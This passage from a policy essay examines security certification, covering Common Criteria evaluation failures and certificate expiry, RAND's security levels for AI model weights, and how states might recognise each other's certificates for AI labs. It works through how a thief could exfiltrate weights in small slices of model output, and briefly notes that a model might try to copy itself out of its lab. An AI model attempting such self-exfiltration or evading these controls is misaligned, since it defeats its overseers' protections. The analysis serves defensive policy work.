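Janovsky and colleagues argue that because developers pay the laboratories, the laboratories have a reason to pass products that should fail. *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Švenda, 2025) describes the same conflict between analysing a product rigorously and keeping the customer. Švenda helped discover ROCA and also worked on the sec-certs study.

Švenda lists 26 publicly known flaws and attacks on cryptographic hardware since 1996. Academics found 16 on their own, independent companies five and manufacturers three. Evaluation laboratories were involved in only two, both times with a partner. This is striking because the laboratories can study the design and source code, while outsiders usually have neither. But the list is biased, as he points out. Academics need to publish and independent companies want publicity, whereas a laboratory's findings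 are confidential.

Patel, the former evaluator at an American laboratory, published a study in October 2026 that sorts recurring failures in the evaluation process into nine classes.

| Stage | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Scope | The boundary excludes parts that customers rely on, or includes parts that the developer can't document |
| Choice of profile | The product can't meet a requirement of the profile |
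| Claims | The product behaves differently from its security target |
| Evidence | The documents or test records don't support the verdict |
| Cryptography | The developer can't explain components it bought from others |
| Functional tests | Evaluators test some functions less because they are hard to reach |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers imagine a determined attack, but the laboratory does a limited search |
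| Guidance | The instructions don't lead to the configuration that the laboratory tested |
| After certification | Patches and new settings take the product away from its certified state |

Patel thinks developers could prevent seven of these by preparing better. The other two, the limits of vulnerability analysis and the changes after certification, result from the way the Common Criteria work. An evaluation's budget and end date limit the search for unknown flaws, which could otherwise continue indefinitely. How far the evaluators go depends on their skill, curiosity and remaining time, and Patel argues that commercial pressure has the most influence where they have this freedom.

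The study draws only on public documents, earlier research and one person's work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Patel makes no claims about how common each failure is and has the least direct experience of vulnerability analysis, the class that includes ROCA and EUCLEAK.

A laboratory paid by a government could easily have missed those two flaws, so payment is not a convincing explanation for them. Infineon attributes the discovery of ROCA to new mathematical methods, and Roche believes he was the first to show that this type of calculation could leak a key in this way. He worked on the problem, with long breaks, for about two years. Commercial pressure is a more plausible cause where the attack was simple, as with the certified PIN-entry terminal Patel cites, which researchers defeated with a paperclip.

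Measuring the bias would require comparing evaluations paid for by developers with similar ones paid for by governments, and none of these studies does that. The conflict of interest is a good reason for supervision, but it doesn't by itself prove that laboratories pass bad products on purpose.

### The flaws that evaluation may have prevented

Defenders of certification can reply that its successes are invisible, because public databases don't include flaws that a laboratory finds and the developer fixes before the product goes on sale. Švenda, who is otherwise critical, accepts that manufacturers, laboratories and governments have done a lot to raise the basic level of security. Roche advises people to keep using vulnerable YubiKeys, because even a flawed secure chip protects them better than none.

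Patel's account supports part of this defence. When a security target lists twelve encryption options and the evaluator can get the product to use only nine, the ordinary tests reveal the false claim. If the laboratory knows which components a product contains, it reliably finds their known flaws by searching public sources.

The claim that evaluation prevents flaws would be much stronger with numbers. Certification bodies receive the laboratories' confidential reports and could publish how many exploitable flaws evaluators found each year, and how serious they were, while keeping the products anonymous. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how many flaws evaluation prevents. The sec-certs study found that the most common types of flaw in certified products resemble those in open-source software. This is an unfavourable sign, but the study compares types rather than numbers, so certified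 products could still have far fewer flaws.

The defence is most believable for known attacks and ordinary mistakes, which evaluators are trained to look for. A certificate at a high level is therefore reasonable evidence that a product resisted the attacks known at the time, but weak evidence that nobody will find a new attack. Eighty certificates for closely related chips were not much better evidence than one, because the same gap in knowledge affected them all.

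### Expiry and re-evaluation

The age of a certificate matters, and the CCRA's five-year limit prevents a product from staying on the main list indefinitely because of an old evaluation. When the Common Criteria Portal announced the limit in July 2017, it also published a draft procedure for extending a certificate's validity.

If a developer makes a minor change to its product within the five years, the certification body can issue a maintenance update, but a major change requires a re-evaluation. Whether a change counts as minor or major depends on an impact analysis that the public can't read.

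Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 maintenance updates for certified products later found to have a vulnerability. One update fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the certificate was issued. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions so customers would keep it switched off. Several dismissed flaws as outside the evaluated boundary and referred to the confidential analysis for the reasons.

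Certification bodies also seem to rarely end a certificate early because of a known flaw. The study found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, and only two were for products with a vulnerability in the database. The portal doesn't list the reason a certificate ended, so a buyer can't tell whether an archived product is dangerous or just old. EU law now requires certification bodies to review a certificate after a serious flaw is found, which may make early withdrawals more common in Europe.

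Certificate expiry helps only if evaluators look for something new the next time. EUCLEAK went undetected for almost three five-year periods, and BSI issued seven certificates for one affected group of chips between 2015 and 2024. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the laboratory that did the first evaluation usually does the later ones too. This saves money because its staff already know the product, but they may repeat their own mistakes. Certification bodies could require a different laboratory for every second re-evaluation, or at least for its vulnerability analysis.

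## AI lab security: what would be certified, and what a second state would need

The evaluation laboratories that missed EUCLEAK worked from a common standard, but states have not agreed on one for AI labs. No government appears to certify AI lab security, so a second state has no certificate to recognise yet. A first certificate could draw on several existing scales and drafts.

### RAND's five security levels

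Much of this work builds on a scale from the American research organisation RAND. The scale ranks a lab's defences by the attackers they should stop. For its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

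| Level | Attackers the lab should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good industry practice throughout, with all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and the lab's own staff | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, and two independent layers of security |
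| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

A standard operation is one that the leading agencies can carry out more than 100 times a year. Top-priority operations are the few that matter most to the most capable states.

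The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND describes the levels as a rough tool and judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5. The scale covers only the theft of weights, so a lab could reach SL4 and still be vulnerable to tampering.

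The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of lab security engineers, government specialists and data-centre operators, among others, is trying to turn the top level into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March, is written as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would be kept in enclaves on a network without outside connections. Each enclave would be within a single building and run only tested and signed code. Encryption devices between buildings would need FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 3, so a lab would depend partly on the joint US-Canadian programme. The draft also covers tampering, which the 2024 scale does not.

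The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft adapts American rules for rooms where officials handle secrets, but it lets the lab's chief security officer or site manager approve the buildings and does not provide for outside certification. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

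Protecting the weights isn't enough if a competitor can learn how to train an equally good model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) therefore proposes five more levels for the methods and know-how behind AI systems. This knowledge is much harder to contain, because an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. RAND calls the framework descriptive rather than prescriptive, so a certifier would have to write the requirements.

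### Commitments, laws and audits in late 2026

Since 2023 several labs have published policies that tie stronger safeguards to more capable models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the policies of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic fully include information security. But each company chooses its own requirements and largely judges for itself whether it has met them. Thiergart (2025) estimated in a May talk, *Security*, that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. No lab stated its level publicly.

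Some legislators have made security a legal duty. Brundage and colleagues count it among the risks that California's and New York's AI laws and the EU's code of practice cover in full. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, will require large developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027. Such a law can reassure a foreign government, but it doesn't provide a finding about any particular lab.

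The US federal government has concentrated on what models can do. In July, following a June executive order, it was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). By early August the White House had settled on voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). These tests measure how dangerous a model would be if stolen, which helps to decide how well a lab should guard it, but they don't examine the lab's security. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of the process are confidential. In October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) asked whether it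 stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

An American proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go much further. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Meanwhile, Connecticut has created a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess AI systems against the state's safety and governance goals, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026). It is unclear whether these organisations will examine how a lab protects its weights.

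Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for an audit, in which auditors would examine the whole company. They warn that a company may protect its public service well but leave the stored weights exposed. They also note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier labs. Their plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how sure the auditor can be. At AAL-1, the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out serious deception. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

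A useful certificate would need to give both a security level (SL), for the strength of the lab's defences, and an assurance level (AAL), for how thoroughly they were examined. The SL is like the FIPS 140 levels for cryptographic modules, and the AAL is like a firewall's EAL. An SL4 finding at AAL-1 would depend largely on the lab's own description of its defences.

### Proposals for recognition between states

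*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries instead of labs. Each government would license its own AI companies under agreed standards, and the organisation would check whether the government's oversight met them. A company would have to show that its systems were secure before it got a licence, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need strong protection against hackers. Participating states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to them.

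This is close to how CCRA members check each other, since their experts assess the certification body and leave it to judge the product. The threat to trade would give the scheme more force than the CCRA has. Domestic inspections would also help protect secrets. Trager and colleagues expect that international inspectors of the most advanced labs would learn how to build the systems and eventually spread that knowledge. But with only domestic inspections, a foreign government would know only that the lab's regulator was competent on paper and in the cases the experts had seen.

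*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that comes closer to ordinary recognition. Public AI safety institutes would test models, and would probably have to accept each other's results because a state might give deep access only to its own institute. Accredited private bodies could audit the labs' security. The paper cites earlier research that expects security audits to need less sensitive information than model tests. That may be true of an audit of policies and training records, but an auditor confirming SL4 would have to study in detail how the lab stores and guards its weights.

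Work on verification between rivals has a different aim, which is to check whether a state is obeying limits on AI development. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to do this:

- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use;
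- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- spying.

Verification methods that rely on people could start soon, but determined states could get around the technical methods until researchers solve several hard problems. This work mostly treats lab security as a requirement for verification, since the checks must not leak the models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also treat it as a way to make verification easier. If a lab can keep its weights from leaving a data centre, inspectors can watch that one place instead of searching for copies. Scher and Thiergart list weight security among the measures that states must start on early, and argue that physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready.

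The newest proposals on certification have little to do with theft. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) proposes using certification to connect the many national AI rules, by extending to AI the international networks through which accreditation bodies already accept each other's work. This would be quick to set up, but the CCRA's committee refused in 2006 to rely on compliance with standards alone.

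The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates 24 countries on 22 indicators, including mutual recognition of certification. It found most countries weaker at verification than at setting up institutions. The report's leaders come from two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge, so Chinese and British researchers can discuss mutual recognition in a joint report. However, it excludes military uses and doesn't propose that states inspect each other's labs.

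### How an AI lab differs from a certified product

BSI's certificate for genugate applies to one exact version of the software, but an AI lab hires people, rents new data centres and trains new models all the time. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit findings to become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For lab security, one such assumption would be the number of places that hold the weights, because a single badly guarded copy can defeat the protection of all the others. Site certificates are a better model than product certificates, but they last about two years, which is too long for a lab that changes this quickly.

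**There are few labs.** Product certificates number in the thousands, so foreign experts can only sample them. With five frontier labs, they could look at every file. But recognition would save less money. If ten states each examined five labs, they would carry out 50 examinations instead of five, which governments could afford given what is at stake. Secrecy is a better argument for recognition, because each additional team of inspectors increases the risk of a leak. A certification body with only one or two labs to examine would gain little experience, and might hesitate to fail a company on which its country's AI industry depended.

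An AI lab's attackers include states, which can place an employee inside the lab for five years or use software flaws known only to an intelligence agency. A commercial evaluation laboratory can't do either, though it can attack a smart card with much of the equipment that a real attacker would use. The certifier would probably need an intelligence agency's help to test SL4 properly. The agency might then have to reveal its methods to the AI lab, or keep quiet about a weakness that it wanted to exploit elsewhere.

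**The certification evidence would help a thief.** A Common Criteria report may describe an unfixed flaw in one product. An AI lab's certification file would show where the weights are, who can reach them, which alarms protect them and which faults the lab hasn't corrected. RAND lists secrecy about the weight-protection system among the measures for SL4, so a lab trying to prove it meets SL4 could fall below that level by sharing the whole file widely. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see certain material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

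**The other state may be a rival.** Canada has no obvious reason to want German firewalls to fail, but a government that examines a rival's AI lab may be one of the attackers the lab is supposed to keep out. Trager and colleagues warn that states might use an international monitoring body to learn about other countries' most advanced companies. A rival can still have an honest interest in whether the lab is secure, because criminals or a third state could use stolen weights against the rival too.

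### What state B must see to rely on a level 4 certificate

Suppose state A certifies that a lab protects its best model at SL4. The lab keeps the weights in two data centres, one of which belongs to another company. State B, a close ally of A, uses the model in its ministries and fears that a hostile country will steal it.

B's first problem is that two honest certifiers could apply RAND's list of SL4 measures differently. One measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, and the lab runs the model on 1,000 separate groups of machines, each with its own copy. If the groups together write a trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, at about four bytes each, each group has to send out about four gigabytes a day.

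With the limit set at that amount, a thief who controlled all the output of one group would need 500 days to copy the weights. A thief who controlled 100 groups could take a different part from each and finish in five days. Users would notice if their answers stopped, so a careful thief might use only 1% of the output, and the theft would again take 500 days. B can't tell how much protection the limit provides if A's certificate records only that the lab has one. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about the value of such limits, so A and B would need to agree on figures like these before A issued the certificate.

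B would also need the following information. Some of it A could send, and some B's experts should read only on A's premises.

| What B needs to know | What A could send | What B should read in A |
|---|---|---|
| What SL4 required | The agreed measures and tests | Any exceptions that A allowed, with its reasons |
| Which copies of the weights A examined | The number of copies and the countries where they are | Exact locations and records of transfers |
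| How well the defences held up | The test attackers' skills, time and access, and how often they succeeded | Reports on successful attacks and the repairs |
| Whether A's certifiers were thorough | Their qualifications and procedures | Their questions to the evaluators, and the answers |
| Whether the lab has changed since | Prompt notice of major changes and break-ins | Details of each |

The CCRA's experience suggests that reading files isn't enough. The SL4 measures include regular attempts by the lab to smuggle out its own weights. During their visit, B's experts could choose one of these tests and watch A's evaluators repeat it. They would learn whether the alarms work without taking home a description of them. B's experts should also visit the second company's data centre, since A might have accepted that company's assurances too easily.

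B would still have to trust A's judgement of vetted employees, because A is unlikely to show B their personal files. B's ministries use the model, so B would also need a separate finding on tampering, which SL4 doesn't cover. The certificate also doesn't protect B against A, whose laws may let it demand the weights.

Even an accurate SL4 certificate means only that the lab should stop *most* standard operations by leading agencies. Suppose it stops 95% of them and faces 20 separate attempts while the certificate is valid. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. B could reasonably accept the certificate as evidence of good protection, but should still prepare for a theft.

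If B were a rival, A would probably refuse to show it anything in the right-hand column, leaving B with only A's summaries, which A could falsify. B might learn more from whistleblowers or its own spies. If B's spies had tried to steal the weights and failed, that would be good evidence of the lab's security, but B could hardly publish it. If they had succeeded, B might endorse the certificate so that the lab would not look for the leak. For now, a rival has no sound basis for relying on an SL4 certificate.

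### HAWK and the life of a security review

AI also makes it harder to say how long a security review remains valid. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years without finding a serious weakness. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model took 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's report, according to PostQuantum.com's September article *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

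If breaking a key should take 2¹²⁸ steps, an attack that halves its strength in bits reduces this to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no direct harm. The SL5 draft requires labs to sign the code allowed near their weights. If a lab had used HAWK to do this, an attacker might have been able to forge approval for malicious code. An important part of the lab's certificate would no longer have been true, even though its guards, staff and records had not changed since the certifier inspected them.

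HAWK's mathematics was public, so the model could work on it without getting past guards or gaining an employee's trust. The case therefore doesn't show that AI can undo every security review in 60 hours. The nearest equivalents in an AI lab are encryption, operating systems and the software that separates one user's work from another's, and reviews of these are likely to go out of date fastest. The points system for smart cards has the same weakness, because a model that reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs also lowers a chip's score.

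Certifiers can use the same models. A search that cost as much as the HAWK attack would be cheaper than an EAL4 evaluation, once quoted at $300,000 or more, so a certificate could require a new search whenever a much better hacking model appears. A lab poses an extra difficulty because it may have such a model before anyone else, running inside the defences that the certifier examined. Thiergart and colleagues treat the possibility that a model might try to copy itself out of the lab as an insider threat, but their first draft has no measures specifically against it. The certifier should therefore test the defences with the lab's newest model, even if it is unreleased.

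### Three forms of recognition

States could begin with a baseline that many of them accept, as CCRA members do with EAL2. SL3 would be a sensible choice. The experts agreed more about SL2, but its threat model leaves out insiders, and most labs were already close to it in 2025. Certifiers in different countries could probably check the SL3 measures in similar ways, and the evidence would be less sensitive than for SL4. However, SL3 isn't designed to stop intelligence agencies, the attackers governments fear most. Politicians might conclude that a "certified" lab's weights were safe from China or the United States. The certificate could reduce this risk by naming the attackers it does not cover. Keeping out criminals would still be worthwhile, since a criminal group could sell the weights to anyone.

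A smaller group could accept SL4 certificates from each other, as SOG-IS members did for smart cards. Its members would take part in each other's tests and share attack methods that they would not give to everyone. This arrangement suits the example of A and its ally best. But France, Germany and the Netherlands all had testing laboratories that could practise on chips, whereas very few countries have a frontier AI lab. Most members would have nothing to certify and no way to gain experience, so they would end up relying on the judgement of one or two powerful states. This problem would be partly solved if a lab ran its model in data centres in several member countries. Each country could then examine the site on its own territory, and the state where the lab is based would need to rely on their work too.

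Two states could also examine labs together and issue one certificate, as the United States and Canada do for cryptographic modules. B would not have to worry about what A's certifiers had missed, because its own staff would take part in the examination. Since there are only a few labs, one small team could examine them all and return whenever a lab changed. However, B's government would gain lasting knowledge of how to break into A's most valuable companies. A confidentiality agreement would not stop B's intelligence agency from using what the examiners had learned, and relations between the two states might worsen after the examination. A joint programme is therefore realistic only for states that already trust each other with comparable secrets. If one of them were the United States, they would also need an answer to Conner's question about what American labs may share with a foreign government.
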